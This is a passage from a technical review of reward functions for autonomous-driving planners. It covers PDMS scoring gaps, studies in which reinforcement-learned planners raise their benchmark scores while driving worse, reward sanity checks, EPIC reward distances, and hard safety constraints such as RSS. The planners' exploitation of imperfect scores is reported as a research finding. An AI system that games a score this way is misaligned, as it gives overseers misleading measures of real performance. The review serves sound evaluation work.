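PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress and C for comfort. The TTC term is a score for keeping a safe time to collision, not the time itself. Leaving the drivable area makes the score zero, but hitting a stationary object only halves it.

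Engineers wrote every term of the score, so a failure cannot come from careless raters or too few comparisons. Such a failure shows what can happen when a planner optimises any imperfect score. A learned reward would have the same problem, as well as errors in the feedback.

PDMS has no term for border margin. Of the two merges in the previous section, one has a 5-centimetre margin and a progress of 1.0, and the other has a 60-centimetre margin and a progress of 0.95. If both get full marks for everything else, they score 1.00 and 0.98, so optimisation favours the merge with the 5-centimetre margin.

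Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that PDMS similarly fails to detect driving on the wrong side of the road. They shifted route-following trajectories sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted trajectories that passed the collision and drivable-area checks and matched closely on the other terms. The shifted trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the lane direction, but the average difference in PDMS was only 0.00002.

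When a planner overtakes on a two-way road, PDMS does not reward it for returning promptly from the oncoming lane, as long as no other vehicle affects the collision or TTC terms.

Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after optimisation. The lane-keeping and direction measures below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
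| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 |

Four planners improved their PDMS while their lane keeping got worse, but NoRD improved on all three measures. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole change. Qwen-Drive's change in direction was too small to be statistically clear.

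Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve. Even after training, its PDMS was below the starting score of every other planner in the table. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange solutions. NoRD shows that optimising an incomplete score doesn't always damage what the score leaves out, but a stronger planner might not be able to keep improving in the same way.

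NAVSIM's second version extends the score to include driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and further comfort checks. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with this Extended PDMS (EPDMS), both ReCogDrive planners still appeared to improve, the smaller one from 0.834 to 0.854, because gains on other terms outweighed their worse lane keeping. Developers therefore need to look at the separate terms as well as the total.

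Pass-or-fail terms can also hide changes. The comfort term failed in only 0.14% of the evaluations, so it could hardly distinguish one planner from another. But the smaller ReCogDrive's planned heading became over three times as jittery after reinforcement learning.

### Higher scores, worse driving

PDMS scores the path that a simple model of a car takes when a simulated controller drives it along the planned path. This can smooth out some of the plan's wobbles. To see whether this mattered, Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in 288 closed-loop scenes, with a new plan every half second. They ran each scene once with the controller and once with *playback*, where the car moves exactly as planned. The table gives the change in PDMS after reinforcement learning.

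| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

For Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning reduced the number of road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback. Part of the explanation may be that the car could keep planning to slow down without ever doing so. In an earlier set of playback tests, most of the optimised planner's plans included slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment, compared with only one scene before reinforcement learning.

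The losses show that a gain can depend on details of execution that the score does not measure. Playback is less realistic than a controller, though, so these planners would not necessarily leave a real road this often. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the model's own technical report, describes a better result in another closed-loop simulator, AlpaSim. Reinforcement learning cut the off-road rate from 24% to 12%, but progress fell from 54% to 48% and close encounters rose modestly.

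In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (November 2026) reported a case where the open-loop score and closed-loop success moved in opposite directions. They adapted an existing planner to 13.2 kilometres of recorded city driving, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with an extended version of PDMS. They tested it in 90 four-second events in a simulator that generates the camera images. The original planner had failed in half of these events in open loop.

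| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then the usual reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then the repaired method | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The usual reward produced the best open-loop score but the worst driving. It scored each four-second plan as a whole, but the car followed only about the first half second before planning again. After training on this reward, the planner tended to begin each plan 0.70 metres per second faster than the car was travelling. Such an error barely affected the reward. When the researchers sped up the first part of recorded human trajectories by 1 metre per second, the average score changed by less than 0.001.

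In closed loop, the error repeats with every new plan. If each plan added 0.70 metres per second and nothing slowed the car down, seven plans would make it nearly 5 metres per second (about 18 km/h) faster. In a merge, that extra speed could close a safe gap to the vehicle ahead.

The repaired method, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning, carries out the first part of each plan, updates the car's position and speed, and generates a new plan. It scores the path that results from repeating these steps. The camera images still come from the original recording, which is a reasonable shortcut while the car stays close to the recorded path. The method also rewards initial speed changes within or near the range of human driving.

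Scoring the executed path produced most of the improvement, raising success from 78.1% to 94.4% on its own. Adding the human speed range raised it to 95.2%. Training with generated images did no better, at 93.0%, and a simulated run took 17 seconds with them, compared with 0.9 seconds without.

The fall from 84.4% to 78.1% amounts to only about six events in a test of 90. When the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, the usual reward improved both measures, raising the open-loop score from 0.862 to 0.880 and closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6%. The repaired method reached 90.9% closed-loop success. Open-loop gains can therefore carry over to closed-loop driving, but developers can't assume they will.

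This is compatible with the 0.90 rank correlation between PDMS and closed-loop scores reported earlier. That correlation compares different planners, so it does not measure what happens to a single planner when training raises its score.

A good open-loop score can miss many failures near the road edge, even in a simpler manoeuvre such as turning at a junction. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading planners on 269 junction turns in three photorealistic simulators. The four planners with NAVSIM scores made acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed loop, the six planners passed only 36% of turns on average, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Leaving the road accounted for 38% to 48% of the failures, depending on the simulator, and at-fault collisions with other vehicles accounted for about a tenth.

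Small heading errors often caused failures. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance made planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when the error was in one direction, which differed between planners. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Correcting the heading of each plan in 71 failed turns made 36 of those turns succeed.

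These failures occurred in turns rather than merges, and some of the planners had not been trained on a driving score, so overoptimisation was not necessarily the cause. But a car has less time to correct a heading error on a motorway. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), an uncorrected error of 4 degrees moves it sideways by about 1.7 metres each second, enough to use up a 90-centimetre margin in roughly half a second.

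Closed-loop training also helped here. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded driving raised this to 51%, and further training on situations the model had driven itself into raised it to 76%. The model also improved in two simulators where it had not trained, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Training it to recover from deliberate errors helped it correct more of them, but it did no better on ordinary turns than a version that had simply trained for longer.

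## Testing the reward function itself

A reward function can score any trajectory, including one that no planner has driven. Developers can therefore look for faults in it before training a planner, by scoring trajectories whose correct ranking is obvious. This takes far fewer resources than training a planner and lets them distinguish faults in the reward from faults in the training.

### Eight sanity checks

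*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents the eight manual checks mentioned in the first section and applies them to the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. The last column of the table shows each check applied to a reward learned for merging.

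| Check | What to look for | In a learned merging reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of an outcome | Points for moving right, whatever is there |
| Preference order | A ranking that contradicts clear human consensus | A crash scored above a missed merge |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | Too little difference between a crash and a short delay |
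| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | A swerve between two scored moments |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes the reward does not measure | No input for border margin |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Lane position and edge distance both counting one drift |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until a planner looks right | Replacing clips or raters until a planner looks right |
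| Incomplete description | Unreported details of the task | Unreported clip lengths, rater instructions or skipped pairs |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded particular driving habits, such as staying near the lane centre or keeping away from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues object that such habits can conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward used trial and error, tuning it until the planner drove acceptably. This tuning can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training.

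By this standard, a penalty for a small border margin is arguably shaping too, because passing close to a barrier does no damage in itself. The penalty could discourage a car from giving a cyclist more room. But penalising only contact would ignore near misses, so a margin penalty seems a justified exception, provided developers test what the car would give up to avoid the penalty.

### Crashing, staying parked and the indifference point

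Knox and colleagues checked preference order by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

A reward function that gives points for progress can easily score a crash above staying parked. If it adds 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked scores 0.

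The other two rewards failed a stricter test, which adds a completed trip and looks for the *indifference point*. This is the probability *p* of completing the trip at which setting off scores the same, on average, as staying parked:

score(parked) = *p* × score(completed trip) + (1 − *p*) × score(crash)

Suppose a crash halfway scores −10, staying parked scores 0, and completing a 10 km trip scores +10. Then *p* is 0.5, which means one completed trip for every crash. The completed trip covers 10 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, so driving scores as well as staying parked even if the car has a collision every 15 km. In general:

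km per collision = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × trip length

To raise the figure to 100,000 km, the crash would have to score about −100,000, or 10,000 times the value of a completed trip. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

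Designers have a practical reason for small crash penalties. Early in training a planner crashes constantly, and if the penalty is huge, the planner may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent planner, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the planner improves. Either seems better than leaving the crash penalty too small in the final reward.

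### Applying the tests to a learned reward

Engineers wrote all of these rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what people want, but they suggest that the checks could partly evaluate it. The crash and indifference tests need only scores, so they work on a neural network as well as on a formula. However, rewards fitted to comparisons need extra care in two ways.

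The length of the clips can affect the test's result. Adding 0.1 points per second to a learned reward changes no prediction about two clips of equal length, so raters' answers cannot rule it out. Suppose the 10 km trip takes 600 seconds, the crash comes after 300, and the tester scores the parked car for 600. The scores become 20 for the crash, 60 for staying parked and 70 for completing the trip. Driving now has the same average score as staying parked when *p*, the probability of completing the trip, is 0.8. The result changes from a collision every 15 km to one every 45 km, although people's preferences have not changed. To avoid this, the tester can keep scoring the crashed car at a standstill until 600 seconds have passed.

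The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that comparisons between clips with known outcomes don't measure how much risk people accept. Suppose raters choose waiting over a crash 99.9% of the time, and a successful merge over waiting 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts the crash 6.9 points below waiting and the merge 1 point above it. Attempting the merge therefore has a higher expected score than waiting whenever its probability of success is above 6.9 / 7.9, or about 0.87, even if the car crashes in the remaining attempts, up to about one in eight.

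Few raters would accept that. The 6.9 points measure how consistently they avoided the crash, not how bad they think a crash is. A developer could ask people directly about risks, or set the crash penalty from an outside safety target and learn the rest of the reward from the comparisons.

The same method works for road boundaries. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) simulated a car merging into a lane beside another vehicle. The reward added 1,000 points for merging and deducted 1,000 for a crash and 10 for driving off the road. Counting only these terms, a car that leaves the road once and then merges scores 990, while one that stays in its lane without crashing scores 0.

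The reward also had weighted terms, including one for progress. Raising the progress weight from 1 to 2, while keeping the other weights at 5, 10, 20 and 50, switched the trained planner from merging behind the other vehicle to merging ahead of it. Developers should therefore repeat these tests after even a small change to a reward.

### Matched pairs at the border

A developer can test a reward near borders by scoring pairs of trajectories that differ only in their distance from the border. Zhu and colleagues used a similar design, shifting trajectories into oncoming lanes without changing their speed.

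Shifting the car also changes its distance from other traffic and perhaps how sharply it steers, which could also affect the score. If the reward function takes the border's position from a map, the developer can move the border instead. The car's path, speed and gaps then stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the border. For a reward function that uses camera images, the developer would have to generate new images with the barrier in a different place.

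Testing two margins is not enough to show how the score changes as the car approaches a border. A sweep from 100 centimetres down to 5, and then across the border, shows whether the score falls steadily, drops only at the line or changes erratically. The developer should repeat the sweep at different speeds, on both sides of the car and for each type of border, since a reward could work well for barriers but fail to account for the end of the merging lane. Even small errors in how the reward ranks the margins matter, because GRPO can magnify tiny differences in score.

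A reward function can rank two clips correctly and still weigh margin against progress badly. Testers can learn more by measuring how many seconds of delay offset the reward for 10 centimetres of extra margin. To do this, they delay the car in the wider-margin clip until its score matches that of the narrower-margin clip. Both clips should last equally long, so that the delay appears as distance lost by the end.

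Suppose the two edge weights from the earlier section, −1 and −10, apply to a feature that shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 centimetres, and each second of delay subtracts 0.2 points.

| Change in margin | Delay with the same cost, weight −1 | Delay with the same cost, weight −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm to 50 cm | 0.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 30 cm to 20 cm | 0.7 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
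| 15 cm to 5 cm | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds |

With the smaller weight, a planner would reduce its clearance to a barrier from 15 to 5 centimetres to save 2 seconds. The two weights predict almost the same answers when raters compare margins of 60 and 90 centimetres, but this test distinguishes them. It also gives safety engineers a number they can dispute. A reward that penalises only crossing the border gives 0 seconds in every row.

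A developer would have to decide how many such questions are enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied how a person can check an agent's values with as few questions as possible. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments, and they tried approximate tests in a simulated driving task. A developer has little reason to expect such a short test to be enough for a neural reward with no known structure.

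### What held-out accuracy shows

The usual check is to measure the reward's accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. High accuracy shows that the reward predicts people's choices between clips like those already in the data. A reward that fails this test probably needs more work before anyone trains a planner on it. But the test counts every pair equally, whereas a planner searches for the driving that scores highest.

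Suppose a planner can choose among 10,000 possible merges. The learned reward ranks them all correctly except one, which passes 5 centimetres from a barrier and gets the highest score. Only 2 in every 10,000 pairs include that merge, so the reward ranks at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. A planner that maximises the reward will still choose that merge every time. Researchers call the resulting loss *regret*, which is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus that of the planner's behaviour. In this example, the regret could be as large as the scene allows despite the reward's high accuracy.

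Tien and colleagues saw something similar in the reaching task described earlier, where a robot trained on an accurate reward usually failed. The reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Across their experiments, a reward's accuracy was not strongly related to the robot's performance, and in some cases a more accurate reward produced a worse robot.

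*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), an analysis of language models, reports that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading if the model being trained produces outputs that differ substantially from those in the benchmark. A driving developer can partly correct for this before training by generating thousands of candidate trajectories for each scene, as Katz and colleagues did, and asking people to compare the ones the reward function scores highest. Accuracy on those pairs is worth reporting separately.

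Accuracy also depends on how subtle the differences are. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models for robots that handle objects, using people's scores for real robot videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models kept giving high rewards as the lid knocked into the bowl. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of bad examples in the training data, and found that showing one of the models real videos of failures improved its agreement with people. None of these tasks involved driving, but a merge that leaves a 5-centimetre gap looks much like one that leaves 60, so accuracy could easily fall near the border between safe and unsafe merges.

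### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another approach compares the learned reward with a trusted one across many situations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this comparison can reveal faults that watching a trained planner would miss. Suppose people most want a car to take a clear gap, would accept waiting, and would hate to see it squeeze along the barrier. A reward that ranks squeezing above waiting still produces good driving as long as there is a clear gap, so the fault appears only when the gap closes.

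Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores differences between rewards that can't change which behaviour is best. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is one such difference. Another is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step, where Φ is any bounded score for situations and γ is the discount factor. Over a long drive these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the drive began. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the resulting measure as unaffected by scale, shift and shaping.

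The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Gleave and colleagues call this the coverage distribution.
2. Adjust both rewards with averages over states and actions, which removes any shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards across the sample.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

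"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" gives an example that resembles driving near a barrier. It compares two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards lead to the same best path, so watching it would not distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, where 0 would mean they are equivalent.

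However, EPIC's result depends on the sample. To exploit this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot that scores higher than the real goal. The table shows the distances of Mirage and a reward learned from preferences from the true reward, using three different samples.

| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture | True reward earned after training |
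|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than the learned reward on random or expert movement, because neither sample visited the false goal often. Only the mixture showed that Mirage was worse. Recorded human driving is like the expert sample, and the false goal could easily be a narrow strip beside a barrier. Anyone who uses EPIC for driving should therefore mix recordings with trajectories chosen to stray towards the border.

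Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

The size is the root mean square of the true reward over the sample. K must be large enough that, at any moment, no transition is more than K times as likely under the best planner for either reward as it is in the sample. If close border approaches make up 1 in 10,000 sampled transitions but half of the planner's transitions at some moment, K is at least 5,000. If the sample contains none, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold.

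The limit is loose even with perfect coverage. When K is 1, the reward size is 1, γ is 0.99 and the distance is 0.05, it allows a regret of 80, while a drive that earned 1 point at every step would total only 100.

*STARC* (2023) criticises the guarantee on different grounds. It measures regret relative to how much reward the planner could gain or lose in the environment, proves that EPIC does not limit regret measured this way, and proposes an alternative family of distances. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) changes the calculation to use knowledge of how the environment behaves, which avoids scoring learned rewards on situations far outside their training data. It makes sense to exclude impossible situations, such as a car jumping between lanes, but a tester should make sure that the sample still includes a car 5 centimetres from a barrier, which is possible.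 The method also assumes that the environment behaves much the same in testing and in use.

More fundamentally, nobody has the true reward for merging. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and putting more trust in larger groups that agree. But rewards that all lack an input for the road edge could agree and all be wrong. A hand-written border penalty may be a more useful reference, since a developer can measure how far each learned reward departs from it on border trajectories.

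### Bounding the loss from an uncertain reward

When the data leave several rewards plausible, a developer can ask how badly a given planner might do under any of them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) does this using recorded driving or other demonstrations. The method samples many possible rewards, favoring those that better explain the demonstrations. For each reward, it calculates how much the planner loses compared with the best planner for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of these losses.

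Suppose there are 1,000 sampled rewards and the developer wants a limit that covers 95% of the probability. The 950th loss would be a natural choice, but it could be too low by chance. For 95% confidence, the method takes the 961st:

1,000 × 0.95 + 1.645 × √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) − 0.5 ≈ 960.8, rounded up

Brown and Niekum tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. They ranked three planners using one demonstration of 100 safe steps. They compared their limit with a simpler one based on how much each planner's time in each lane and in collisions differed from the demonstration's.

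| Planner | Collisions | Simpler limit on loss | Bayesian limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The simpler method ranked the only safe planner last. Collisions were rare compared with time spent in each lane, so the method penalized this planner more for preferring the right lane than it penalized the others for crashing. The Bayesian method ranked all three correctly because it considered which rewards would explain each action in the demonstration. This is a good argument against judging a planner by its overall resemblance to recorded driving. The comparison provides little evidence about road borders, since all three planners were designed to stay on the road.

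The limit depends on the reward being a weighted sum of known features, so a missing border feature makes it wrong without any warning. The method also needs a setting for how reliably the demonstrator chose good actions. When demonstrators in a grid task acted at random a fifth of the time, assuming too much reliability often made the limit too low. Brown and Niekum assumed that all weights were equally likely before seeing any demonstrations, and did not test other starting assumptions. Their method must also solve a new planning problem for every sampled reward, which would be hard for realistic traffic.

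The limit applies to average loss, which can stay low despite rare disasters. The method scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, so a collision lasting one step adds at most 1 point to the loss. If this happens in one merge in 10,000, it adds at most 0.0001 to the average loss. Estimating crash rates requires separate statistics.

The treatment of uncertainty may be the most useful part for border driving. In one grid example, a demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. A planner that followed the most likely reward treated red as only slightly worse, while one that minimised the high loss avoided red squares in case they were much worse. Applied to an uncertain edge weight, the second approach would keep a car further from the barrier. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the limit on the high loss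 to choose the next questions, picking those whose answers would reduce that loss the most.

### How well automatic judges match people

Having people check thousands of trajectories is slow, so researchers have trained models to do it. An accurate model can be used to test a learned reward or even replace it.

The *DriveCritic* dataset contains 5,730 pairs of trajectories from NAVSIM, 1,166 of them for testing. Its developers chose scenes where the human driver had a low score for lane keeping or progress, such as when a car moves over to pass a stopped vehicle. One researcher labelled the whole test set, and nobody measured whether other people would agree with the labels.

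In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) later removed the pairs they considered ambiguous, leaving 862. Their judge uses a vision-language model to select the EPDMS rules that suit the scene, then calculates the score from them. The table shows how often each method picked the clip labelled as better.

| Method | All 1,166 pairs | 862 filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
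| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | not reported | 82.8% |
| Always picking the human driver's clip | 78.2% | 70.5% |

The last row follows from the labels in the full set and, in the filtered set, from a measure of distance from the human's path, which is zero for the human's own clip. DriveCritic did slightly worse on the full set than this trivial rule, although its input didn't identify the human's clip. Swapping the order of the two clips also changed its answer in 18% of pairs. EPDMS scored low partly because the developers looked for scenes where it seemed to misjudge human drivers.

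DriveJudge's 82.8% is a clearer improvement. Sun and colleagues also collected a larger dataset of 33,577 two-second windows from recorded driving, again choosing scenes where human drivers scored badly under the rules. Annotators judged the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of the windows. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable window picked at random from the test set, DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. That makes it useful for finding scenes that people should look at, but too unreliable to approve a merge. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested it in closed loop or as a training reward.

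Neither dataset has a category for cars that come close to the road border. Both clips in each DriveCritic pair had full marks for staying on the drivable area, which a car gets whether it is 5 or 60 centimetres from the border. DriveCritic's lane-keeping score fails a car only if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over 2 seconds, so a half-second swing towards a barrier passes.

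DriveJudge's failures include a class called "safety buffer", and in one published example, a driver reasonably moves right to keep clear of a barrier on the left. But Sun and colleagues report no separate accuracy for such cases, and none of the rules available to the judge measures the car's distance from the border. The judge can also switch off the drivable-area rule when the scene seems to justify it, and its instructions list roadworks as an example. If it does so by mistake where a barrier has narrowed the lane, a plan that crosses the border loses no points under that rule.

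## Keeping safety limits outside the learned reward

A planner that maximises a total score will accept a little more danger for enough extra progress, even if the reward passes the tests in the previous section. A *hard constraint* prevents this trade because it is a limit the planner may not break for any amount of reward. Human feedback can then settle matters of style, such as whether to merge ahead of or behind another car, but only among trajectories that stay within the limits.

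### Why a huge crash penalty is not enough

The obvious alternative is to keep safety in the reward and make the crash penalty enormous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that this makes learning impractical. In their example, a planner learns to overtake. Every attempt without an accident scores between −1 and 1, with high scores for smooth, completed overtakes and low ones for staying in lane. An accident has probability *p* and scores −*r*. The argument has four steps, shown here with *p* at one in a million:

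1. Accidents lower the average reward by *p* × *r*. If *r* is 1,000, that is only 0.001 points. Completing an overtake instead of giving up can gain 2 points, so a reckless planner recovers the loss by completing one extra overtake in every 2,000 attempts.
2. To discourage this, *r* must be at least of order 1/*p*, or about 1 million.
3. The variance of the reward is roughly *p* × *r*². With *r* at 1/*p*, this equals 1/*p*, which is also 1 million.
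4. The standard error of an average over *n* attempts is √(variance / *n*). Getting it down to 0.1 takes 1,000,000 / 0.1², or 100 million attempts.

At 25 seconds each, 100 million attempts would take about 79 years of driving, just to measure the average reward of one version of the planner. Training also requires finding which changes would improve the planner, which is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind an accident probability of one in a billion, which would require 100 billion attempts by the same calculation.

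The argument is sound for a planner that learns from ordinary attempts and gets no warning before a crash. Developers can weaken it by simulating dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correcting the average for this, or by penalising near misses, which are more common than crashes. They would still need the right penalty, and comparisons are a poor way to set it because raters' answers may put a crash only a few points below waiting, as the indifference test showed.

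### Learned desires and a constrained planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the planner in two. The learned part outputs *desires*: a target speed, a target position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way, go ahead, or keep clear). The other part, which is not learned, converts these desires into costs and searches for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the hard constraints. The trajectory may not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle is expected to be at about the same time.

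When another car is labelled "give way", the automated car incurs no penalty if it reaches the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other car. If it arrives only 0.2 seconds after, the penalty is 0.3. The planner can accept that penalty to satisfy another desire, but it cannot choose a trajectory that breaks a constraint. A badly learned desire may therefore cause an awkward or missed merge, but not a path through another vehicle's predicted position.

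Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues learned the desires by imitating human drivers and then using reinforcement learning in a simulator, though in principle the desires could be learned from people's comparisons. They tested the design on a double merge, where traffic arrives from two sides and some vehicles on each side must cross to the other. They call the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and report no collision rate, so the case for the design depends on its logic.

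The constraints rely on predictions of what other drivers will do. If another driver unexpectedly speeds up into the gap, a plan that met every constraint can still end in a crash. The plans in the demonstration covered only one second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs about 6 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so a plan can avoid collisions for one second but leave the car unable to avoid one afterwards.

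### How much space to leave

In 2017 the same three researchers proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that deals with this problem. Its following-distance rule assumes a bad case in which the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, while the one behind accelerates until it responds and then brakes less hard.

minimum gap = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*ᶠ² / (2*B*)

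Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ᶠ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear vehicle's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is the minimum braking rate it will achieve, and *B* is the front vehicle's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose an automated car merges at 25 metres per second behind a lorry travelling at 22. For illustration, let *ρ* be 0.5 seconds, and let *a*, *b* and *B* be 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 30.25 = 67 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, the TTC would be a comfortable 10 seconds, but the rule would forbid the merge because the car could not stop in time if the lorry braked hard.

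The merging car must also leave enough room for the vehicle behind it. If that vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other values are the same, it needs 96 metres. The gap between the lorry and the vehicle behind must then be 163 metres plus the length of the merging car. In heavy traffic, such a gap may not appear before the merging lane ends.

Assuming that both rear vehicles brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4 reduces the total from 163 metres to 95. Choosing that value involves much the same trade-off between safety and progress as setting reward weights, but an assumption about braking is easier to check than a weight in a neural network. Perception errors also change the required distance. If the lorry is really travelling at 20 metres per second instead of 22, the car needs 72 metres behind it, not 67.

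### Learning preferences under fixed rules

Developers can also build the limits into the formula that learns from comparisons. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) expresses traffic rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "the border margin is always at least 0.5 metres".

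A trajectory gets a positive score for a rule it obeys and a negative score for a rule it breaks. For an "always" rule, the score comes from the trajectory's worst moment. When two rules must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two. The method then uses people's comparisons to learn a positive weight for each part of the formula.

Suppose the second rule is that the time gap to other vehicles is always at least 2 seconds.

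| Merge | Margin above 0.5 m | Time gap above 2 s | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.45 | 3.0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A. If people prefer A, the method can learn weights such as 1 and 0.3, which reverse the order. But a negative score stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, so C, which passes 5 centimetres from the border, stays below A and B even if every rater prefers it.

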